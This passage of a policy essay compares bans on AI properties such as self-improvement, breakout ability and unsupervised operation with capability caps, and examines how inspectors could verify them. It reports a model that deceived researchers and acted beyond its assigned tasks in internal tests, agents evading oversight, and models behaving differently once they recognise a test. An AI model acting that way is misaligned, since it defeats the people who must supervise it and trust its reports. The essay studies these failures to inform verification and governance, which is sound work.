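A company can also refuse to release a system because of how it behaves when people let it act on its own. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

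OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. However, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the next model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

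High ability alone had not stopped OpenAI from releasing a model before. It delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing but released it in early September despite its Critical rating, Axios reports. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical. OpenAI's standard for conduct held back only GPT-6.1 Astra, but a capability cap low enough to stop that model would probably have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra too.

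OpenAI set that standard itself and could have lowered it. But the two failures would have mattered under any rule that relied on people monitoring agents. A supervisor of hundreds of agents cannot read every command and has to rely partly on the agents' own reports of what they did. If those reports are false, the supervisor may not know to step in.

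## Can inspectors check that a banned property is absent?

OpenAI could judge GPT-6.1 Astra because it had the model, records of what the model did and the staff who built it. An outside inspector starts with none of these and has to use whatever a company or country reveals to infer whether it is obeying a rule.

A very large training run is hard to hide. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, Scher (2025) notes that one H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much electricity as a town, and companies often announce where they are building such data centres. Scher also estimates that about three factories make the central component of all these chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory.

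These signs get weaker as the cap gets lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. According to Scher, the treaty's rules on chips would start at about eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of its rated maximum, eight of them would need about ten years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 36 days to reach 10²². Someone with so few chips could hardly break the ban, but could train a model above the approval threshold without anyone noticing.

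A banned property might leave no physical trace. Breakout ability is stored in the same billions of numbers as the model's ability to write a poem, and it uses no extra electricity. Whether anyone supervises an agent depends on software settings and on what staff do. Whether AI is improving AI depends on who makes the decisions inside a laboratory.

Inspectors would therefore need different kinds of access for different bans. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard names for levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between. Even white-box access would not be enough for two of the three usual property bans, because the evidence is in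 the company's records rather than in the model.

| Rule | Observable signs | Method | Intrusiveness | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Agents that plan and start experiments, heavy internal use of models | Research logs, staff interviews, checks on what data centres compute | Very high, because it exposes unreleased research | People sign off decisions that AI made |
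| Ban on breakout ability | Successful escapes in tests | Repeated tests with safeguards off | Moderate, since black-box access to an unprotected model may be enough | The model behaves differently in tests, or gains the ability later |
| Ban on unsupervised operation | Agent actions that nobody approved or watched | Permission settings, agent logs, staff rotas, unannounced visits | High, because it exposes daily work and perhaps customers' data | Supervision is genuine only during the visit |
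| Compute cap, for comparison | Chips, power use, buildings | Chip registers and checks on what data centres compute | Lower, if inspectors can check the totals without seeing the models | Hidden data centres |

### What a clean test result proves

Capability tests are the most developed of these methods, and AISI and several private organisations already run them. The inspector chooses a task that represents the banned ability, such as taking over a computer outside a standard confined network. The company supplies a version of the model without safeguards. The inspector gives the model good tools and enough time, has it attempt the task repeatedly, and counts the successes.

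A success is strong evidence that the model has the ability. Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose the model has the same chance p of breaking out in every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln(0.05) is about −3. A higher breakout rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

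| Attempts without a breakout | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An inspector would therefore learn little from seeing a model fail twelve attempts, about as many as AISI gave each of its newest models on the Zero Energy network. A government could afford 300 attempts, but they would not be trivial to run. Under the strict definition of breakout set out earlier, each attempt can last a week and cost $10,000, so all 300 would cost up to $3 million. To finish within a week, the inspector would need 300 copies of the network.

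Even then, a bound of 1% still allows many breakouts if customers run the model constantly. If n tests are clean and the model then has N opportunities to break out in real use, the bound allows about 3N/n breakouts. For a popular product, no regulator could run enough tests to bring that number below one.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In AISI's replication tests, some models refused to continue after recognising that they were in a simulation. Suppose a model breaks out in 5% of real attempts but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 98% of tests. It would then break out in one test in 1,000, and the chance of 300 clean runs would be about 74%. The inspector would probably report a rate below 1% for a model whose real rate was 5%. More runs of the same kind would eventually expose this model, but they would not expose a model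 that recognised every test.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that evaluations must be hard to game. It warned in May 2026 that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to engage qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators' access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning has a better chance of noticing when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

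A dishonest company might also identify an inspector from the wording of the prompts or the internet address they came from, and fake the results (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

Random testing is also a poor guide to whether people who search for a way around a model's safeguards will find one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that statistical error bounds are insufficient for this reason. A trick that turns up in one of a million random prompts will almost certainly be missed in 300 trials, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The problem is most serious for bans that rely on a model refusing to do something. When a ban covers the ability itself, inspectors can avoid the problem by testing with safeguards off.

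A model can also gain the banned property after it passes inspection. Its developer might train it further, connect it to new tools or give it more time to reason. A pass covers only the version and setup that were tested, so a law would have to say which changes require a new test. If every change required one, evaluators could not keep up. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are already evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

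### Logs and internal use

Testing public products would miss most of what a ban on self-improvement covers. Baker and colleagues note that such tests cannot reveal private uses of AI, including unsafe research and development. An inspector would have to see how a company uses its own models.

The company might first list every model it runs, including unreleased ones, and every agent with access to research code. The inspector would compare this list with records of chip use to find anything the company left out. To check a ban on unsupervised operation, the inspector could then pick hours at random, look up what an agent did in each, and trace its actions to a person who approved them or was watching.

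The 3/n bound is more useful here than in a capability test because an agent does not know while it works which hours an inspector will later choose, and it cannot go back and behave better. If 300 randomly chosen agent-hours all had a supervisor, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all agent-hours lacked one. But a company that runs 1,000 agents continuously accumulates 168,000 agent-hours a week, so up to about 1,680 of them could still have been unsupervised.

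The result also depends on complete and accurate logs. The company might omit some agents from them, and some agents might avoid the monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents evaded oversight because of weaknesses in their developers' controls.

Self-improvement is harder to find in a log. The records can show that a model started an experiment and that an engineer approved it, but not whether the engineer understood the plan. An interviewer could ask the engineer to explain, without help from the model, why the experiment was worth running. But without a clear definition of self-improvement, even an inspector who knew exactly what had happened might not be able to tell whether it was a violation. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover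 a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

Few outsiders have had this kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observed in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their conclusions less reliable.

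### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for its competitors.

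Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Anthropic would give evaluators desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish key findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and report what access they had not received. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed support within hours. But Ough notes that OpenAI announced a safety unit called Superalignment in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

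Evaluators published their own terms on 18 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the companies, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
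- Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

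The last condition reasonably allows exceptions for customers' sensitive data, but this makes a ban on unsupervised operation harder to check. The evaluators could see how a company supervises its own agents, but perhaps not how customers supervise the many more agents they run. The evaluators might also miss a customer using the company's product to automate AI research.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had already tried this, as Charnock and colleagues describe. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure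 data. They also had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These pilots show that outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. They are weaker evidence that outsiders could certify that a company is doing nothing forbidden. One person examining one system for three weeks can find a flaw in a monitor, but ruling out a secret research programme would require examining the whole laboratory.

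Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and examine three areas: how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. This would help to check bans on breakout and unsupervised operation. It would not directly measure how much of the research is directed by AI, although they suggest that embedded evaluators might later check compliance with commitments on the pace of development. Models could also change a lot between quarterly reports. In *TasteVal*, the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments was doubling about every three months.

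In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a White House accord with six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Both arrangements remain voluntary. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

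People also disagree about who should inspect. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk. The problem would be worse between rival countries, since neither would probably accept an evaluator chosen by the other side's companies. Each would probably want its own inspectors, and would have to let the other side's inspectors see its most valuable research. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks, such as supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. A waiting period might deter someone from selling secrets to another company, but would do little to stop an inspector who reported to a foreign government.

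### Interviews and whistleblowers

Laboratory staff know things that logs do not record, so inspectors can interview them separately and look for inconsistencies. A whistleblower programme can also protect and reward employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because they have precedents and need no new technology. They are much less sure how well the programmes work, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

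A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87% if 100 people know and about 18% if ten do.

Relying on whistleblowers is harder under a ban on recursive self-improvement, because the banned activity reduces the number of people who need to know about it. A conventional frontier laboratory needs many researchers and engineers, but as AI takes over more of their work, fewer people remain who could report a violation. A fully automated project might need only the people who maintain the machines. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a programme early, while it still depends on a large staff.

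### Accounting for the chips

Inspectors could avoid some of this reliance on people by checking what the machines compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and when. An inspector reruns a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and checks that the results match. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the hours the chips could have run, too few hours remain for a violation.

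For example, 10,000 H100s could run for 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator declares that 6.9 million of these went to answering customers' questions, and the sample confirms it. At the rate assumed earlier, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours could supply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, too little for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The accounts would therefore show that the data centre had kept to the treaty's cap that month.

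They would not show that it had kept to a ban on automated AI research. Each attempt at a *TasteVal* problem used one chip for 40 hours, so the same unexplained time would be enough for 7,500 attempts. AI research consists largely of small experiments, so a 4% error that hardly matters under a compute cap could hide a substantial research programme.

Inspectors might also physically limit a data centre by slowing the connections between groups of chips. These groups constantly exchange large amounts of data in a large training run, but need to exchange much less when a trained model answers questions. Slower connections would therefore make large training runs very inefficient while allowing normal use of finished models. Scher cautions that this might stop working if developers got better at training across poorly connected chips. It also does little to limit automated research, because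 an AI agent that plans experiments is a finished model in normal use, and the connections within each group would remain fast enough for many of its experiments.

Inspectors could learn more from hardware that reports its own use. A chip with suitable security features could run only approved software and record its activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues expect severe security problems because the company or government under inspection owns the chip and can tamper with it. Insecure chips might need replacing. Inspectors could instead attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure the chips' power use to estimate how much they are computing.

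Most of this is still research. Some security features are already common in chips, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that, until researchers made substantial progress, cheats could probably get around both the built-in and the attached devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still have to analyse the record to work out how the chips had been used, and it would not cover undeclared chips.

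In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. They argued that the necessary tools did not yet exist, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

### Is conduct easier to see than ability?

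Supporters of property bans can reasonably reply that a government avoids some of these difficulties if it bans automated AI research itself, because it then doesn't have to look for a latent ability to do it. To outpace its rivals, an automated research programme would need a great many chips for months. Its agents would issue millions of commands, and it would use a lot of computing that no customer was paying for. All of this is easier to detect than an ability in a stored model that nobody is running, so a ban on running such a programme at scale is easier to check than a ban on models capable of it.

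But inspectors would also have to tell the programme apart from permitted work. From outside, a data centre where AI directs the research looks much like one where people direct it, and a company can have innocent reasons for heavy internal use of its models. Inspectors would need the research records to tell the difference. Scher concedes in a talk that verifying a ban on AI research looks hard and is one of the treaty's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, intelligence gathering and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and others may be undesirable.

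A property ban needs much of the same checking as a compute cap. An inspector cannot test a model or read its logs without knowing that it exists, so someone has to look for hidden data centres under either rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden data centre, however good the tests of declared models are. Their methods cover only operations that use thousands of chips over several months, and a stolen or downloaded model that can break out might run on far fewer chips.

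The claim that property bans are easier to check is therefore wrong when the alternative is a high compute cap. It is more plausible when the alternative is a ban on superintelligence with no numerical limit, because an inspector would then have to measure general intelligence, which is harder than testing whether a model can escape from a particular network. A compute cap is easy to check partly because training compute is not itself what people fear. An inspector could correctly certify that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and still learn very little about whether it was dangerous.

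Inspectors will also have less time to act as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster than it could have at the start. Even if the gap between their AI systems has not changed, the other country has less time to respond and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In the model, cheaper monitoring and a faster response both keep the agreement workable for longer. A ban on self-improvement would probably need an especially fast response, because a successful violation would itself speed up the violator's progress.

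## Why might a rival accept a property ban and refuse a capability cap?

A government that signs a capability cap gives up everything it could have done with more powerful AI, including uses in medicine and manufacturing. Under a ban on recursive self-improvement, it could still train and sell larger models, as long as people did the research. This may matter a great deal to China. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the whole economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all important work. If Chan is right, a low cap would threaten Beijing's main goal for AI, while a ban on self-improvement would mostly not affect it. A ban on unbounded AI would be harder to accept, because a strict regulator could use it to take chat assistants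 off the market.

A property ban also avoids part of the dispute over who stays ahead. A capability cap could let the weaker side catch up or make the leader's advantage permanent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also most likely to repel Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. A property ban sets no common ceiling, so both sides can keep competing with human researchers and more chips. It would still affect them differently, since the country with the best models would give up the most useful research assistants and the country behind would lose a possible way to catch up fast.

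The third reason a rival might accept a property ban is self-interest. An AI that escapes control may do its first damage in the country that built it, so a government could want to avoid building one whatever its rivals do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario describes such a deal, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions that still allows very fast economic growth. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may see no need for it. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A confident rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a downfall it doesn't expect. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project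 conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Agreement may therefore be easiest while neither side is sure of winning.

### A model of the decision

A simple model separates what a state gains by breaking a ban from what it risks. Let B be the strategic gain from building the forbidden system. Let q be the chance that the state loses control of the system, and L the harm it would then suffer itself. Let d be the chance that others catch it, and P the penalty. The state breaks a property ban if:

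B > qL + dP

A cap also costs the state the civilian value of more capable AI, V. Breaking the cap would recover that value, so the state breaks it if:

B + V > qL + dP

Suppose that B is 100 and V is 50, in arbitrary units. If the state breaks either rule, it expects a 20% chance of losing control, a loss of 300, and a 50% chance of being caught, a loss of 120. Its expected losses are therefore 60 + 60 = 120. Breaking the property ban would gain it only B, which is less than 120, so it complies. Breaking the cap would gain it B + V = 150, which is more than 120, so it breaks the cap.

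The same numbers give the lowest chance of detection at which the state would comply:

| Assumptions | Property ban | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 75% |
| Chance of losing control is 10% | 58% | 100% |
| Strategic gain is 200 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

A property ban can therefore hold with much weaker inspection than a cap. It may need to, because a ban on self-improvement is harder to check than a high compute cap. However, if inspectors would catch 80% of violations of the cap but only 30% of violations of the property ban, expected losses would be high enough to protect the cap (156) but not the property ban (96).

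Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse a similar choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risks, and only one gets there first. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. When the risks seem larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The countries can get stuck in a position where neither gains by changing course alone, although both would gain by changing together.

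Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks. If Washington put the chance of losing control at 20% and Beijing put it at 2%, a ban that suited one might not restrain the other. Martin observes that companies face a similar dilemma; investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of the leading American laboratories called for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

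A government might try to draw the line between B and V directly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. This distinction would be hard to enforce on the model itself, because the same general model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

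### Self-improvement may be what rivals want most

The numerical example keeps B at 100, but self-improvement may account for most of that gain. If so, the narrow ban forbids the one use that could decide a contest between states, and the uses it still allows matter less in that contest.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider fully autonomous AI research the most plausible path to dominance. They argue that a country with self-improving AI could leap ahead, in response to critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, who doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. If a country with an eight-month lead did this while its rival continued at the normal pace, it would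 end the year nine years and eight months ahead.

If the gain were 200, as in the last row of the table, the original penalty of 120 would be too low to enforce the ban. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to rise to 280. Whether B is near 200 depends on how strong the self-improvement loop becomes, which the growth model leaves uncertain.

Governments may want the other banned properties too. An intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks needs much the same skills that an AI system would use to escape its own network. The service might readily promise never to let an AI escape, yet refuse to give up an AI that could. Commanders may also want systems that can act faster than a person can approve.

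The danger of breaking the ban may grow along with the gain, which would give a state more reason to comply. During autonomous AI research, systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with little human supervision. If the chance of losing control rose to 60%, the state's expected loss from that alone would be 180. With the original penalty and a 50% chance of detection, even a gain of 200 would not justify breaking the ban.

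Even a high risk of losing control might not deter a state from building self-improving AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call self-improvement "a powerful lure" and warn that competing states might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control. A government that expects a rival to dominate it may think it has little to lose by taking that risk.

Beliefs about B matter as much as its true size. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI appeared. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the first country to reach advanced AI won't necessarily win, because another could pull ahead later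 if it copes better with AI accidents, misuse and disruption. If more officials believed this, they would expect to lose less by accepting a ban on self-improvement.

### Would states sabotage a rival's project?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposes a different way to stop a state for which B is very large. It argues that a major power would threaten to disable a rival's project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance. The means would range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

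MAIM works by preventing the gain, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation. In the payoff model, a state whose project others always sabotage on discovery gets B only if it stays hidden. It then also avoids the risk of losing control of a finished system. It breaks the ban if:

(1 − d)(B − qL) > dP

With B at 200 and the other numbers at their original values, the state complies once the chance of detection reaches about 54%. Without sabotage, even certain detection was not enough to make it comply. The 54% figure assumes that others find the project in time and that the sabotage works.

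Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project would often work. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to shelter easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a few suppliers make the best hardware. The trigger for sabotage would be a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with full autonomy, not the AI-assisted research that companies already do. The threat therefore targets roughly what a ban on self-improvement would forbid, and it could exist without a treaty.

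The main criticism is that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or might miss a new algorithm and let China win. Chips and data centres reveal little about algorithms, and the article cites the surprise in Washington when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress could also be too fast, and spread across too many sites, for spies to follow. Spying could raise tensions too, since an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

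If each side thinks the other will strike as soon as it detects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike earlier, so fear of an attack could cause one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that radar can show that nuclear missiles are in the air, but the evidence of runaway self-improvement might be the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. A state that could cripple its rival's computing might also use that power in an unrelated dispute.

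Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They recommend that states start with milder interventions and keep discussing what each side would find intolerable. They respond to the worry that self-improvement might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years.

Their answer is fair, but it doesn't make a shift to autonomous research easier to detect from outside. Researchers at RAND also object that sabotage takes away only what the rival would have given up by stopping. In the payoff model P is then zero, and a state with B greater than qL does best to try whenever the chance of detection is below 100%, if it ignores the money it might waste. The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if failure leaves it worse off than stopping would have.

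The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* says that threats of sabotage assume there is a level of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt before AI becomes smarter than people. Inspections would make this assumption more plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting inspections, while Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Under either approach, both sides would at least know what to look for if they had agreed on a ban.

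### Would a country that kept the ban be defenceless?

A government may refuse even a narrow ban because it fears being helpless against a country that cheats. But much defensive work would remain legal under the ban. A supervised model can search a country's own software for flaws and write repairs for engineers to test. People have time to check the work, because most of it happens before an attack. Bounded systems could sort satellite images, flag unusual network traffic or predict protein structures for a vaccine. A cap would weaken some of these defences, so a government that fears cheating has more reason to refuse a cap than a property ban.

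Speed becomes a problem once an attack begins. Suppose an attacking agent needs 40 steps to take over a network and spends three seconds on each, finishing in two minutes. A defender who needs 30 seconds to approve each response can approve only four in that time.

The defender could approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting any machine that starts copying password files. The system would then act without a person, but its worst mistake would be to take a machine offline for a while. A ban on unbounded AI could allow this if the developer showed that the system could do nothing worse. A ban on unsupervised operation would need an exception for defences with known and tolerable effects, because requiring a person to approve every action would prohibit them.

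No exception of this kind would protect a country from a violator's large research lead. If the violator's AI improved three times as fast as everyone else's, the violator would be a year ahead after six months. A lead of a few months can already matter in hacking, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network showed. A violator with much better AI might find flaws that the defender's systems missed, or design weapons that the defender was not prepared for. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that sole control of superintelligence could even undermine nuclear deterrence.

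Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest how a country might survive a rival's lead. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that an opponent would have less to gain from attacking. Their strategy does not restrict AI progress, but a country bound by a property ban could take the same measures to gain time to discover a rival's violation and respond. These measures would not be enough if the violator's lead kept growing faster than the defender could adapt.

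### The red-teaming of A Narrow Path

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises research competitions, invited participants to look for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant examined how its Phase 0 would work in China and found problems at every level of government.

The plan's independent regulators would be hard to sustain in China. Politicians and favoured businesses could pressure a regulator into overlooking a small omission in a report at first, and eventually a laboratory's work on superintelligence. The participant recommended requiring competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent, because its regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party but work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

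Local officials might protect laboratories even if Beijing wanted to enforce the treaty, because their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. The proposed solution is to strengthen central and international supervision, partly by offering local bodies equipment and training that would also let outsiders see what those bodies were doing.

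Under the payoff model, a property ban should help here. Local officials who want growth care mostly about V, so they would have less reason to shield a laboratory from a rule that left its products on the market. But a laboratory that automated its research might grow faster, which officials far from Beijing could still find attractive.

Companies might also evade the licensing thresholds by training several smaller models, passing an audit and then combining the models into a more capable system. The property bans would still cover the combined system, but an inspector who had seen only the smaller models would not know that it existed. The participant suggested keeping records of models during training and building security features into chips. Party committees inside Chinese technology companies could also enforce the rules, if their members took AI safety seriously.

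China's interests could change after it signed. It still depends partly on foreign chips, so other countries can threaten it with trade restrictions. That threat will weaken as China learns to make its own chips. In the original numerical case, halving the penalty from 120 to 60 reduces the expected losses from 120 to 90. This is less than the strategic gain of 100, so the state breaks the property ban.

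The proposed fix combines sanctions with benefits for members, such as advanced chips, access to markets, a leading role in joint research and a share of the profits from safe AI. Losing these benefits would be a further penalty for a country caught cheating. The participant wanted these incentives in place from the start, not left to Phase 1.

Another entry preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, also found that states had too few incentives to sign. It proposes supervising chips from the factory onwards and halting general AI development until people have better tools for analysing it. That halt would make states less willing to sign, because they would lose much of the civilian value that a narrow ban would let them keep.

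The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published a more hostile account of China's motives. In this view, China favours arms control for AI because it is behind in several important areas and intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply. The account compares this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. The possibility of cheating is a reason to demand inspections, but it doesn't establish what Beijing would do about an AI that threatened Beijing's own control. The pollution campaign suggests that the central government can overcome local resistance when it wants a rule enforced. The red-teaming participant also warned against assuming that China is the main obstacle, because the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be a larger one.

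## What have governments and companies agreed to so far?

No government has signed an international ban on self-improving AI or a cap on how capable AI may become. If the payoff model is right, governments should find the ban easier to accept than the cap. The declarations, bills and company policies of 2026 allow a first check on that prediction, but the declarations are not binding, the bills have not become law, and companies can change their policies.

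### What world leaders signed

The text with the most government support is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

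That last clause comes closest to a limit on AI, but it doesn't specify which capabilities would count or who would measure them. A threshold might concern general ability, or something as specific as breaking out of a standard network. Crossing it would lead to a meeting, but the states there would not have to act. The signatories have therefore accepted neither a property ban nor a capability cap.

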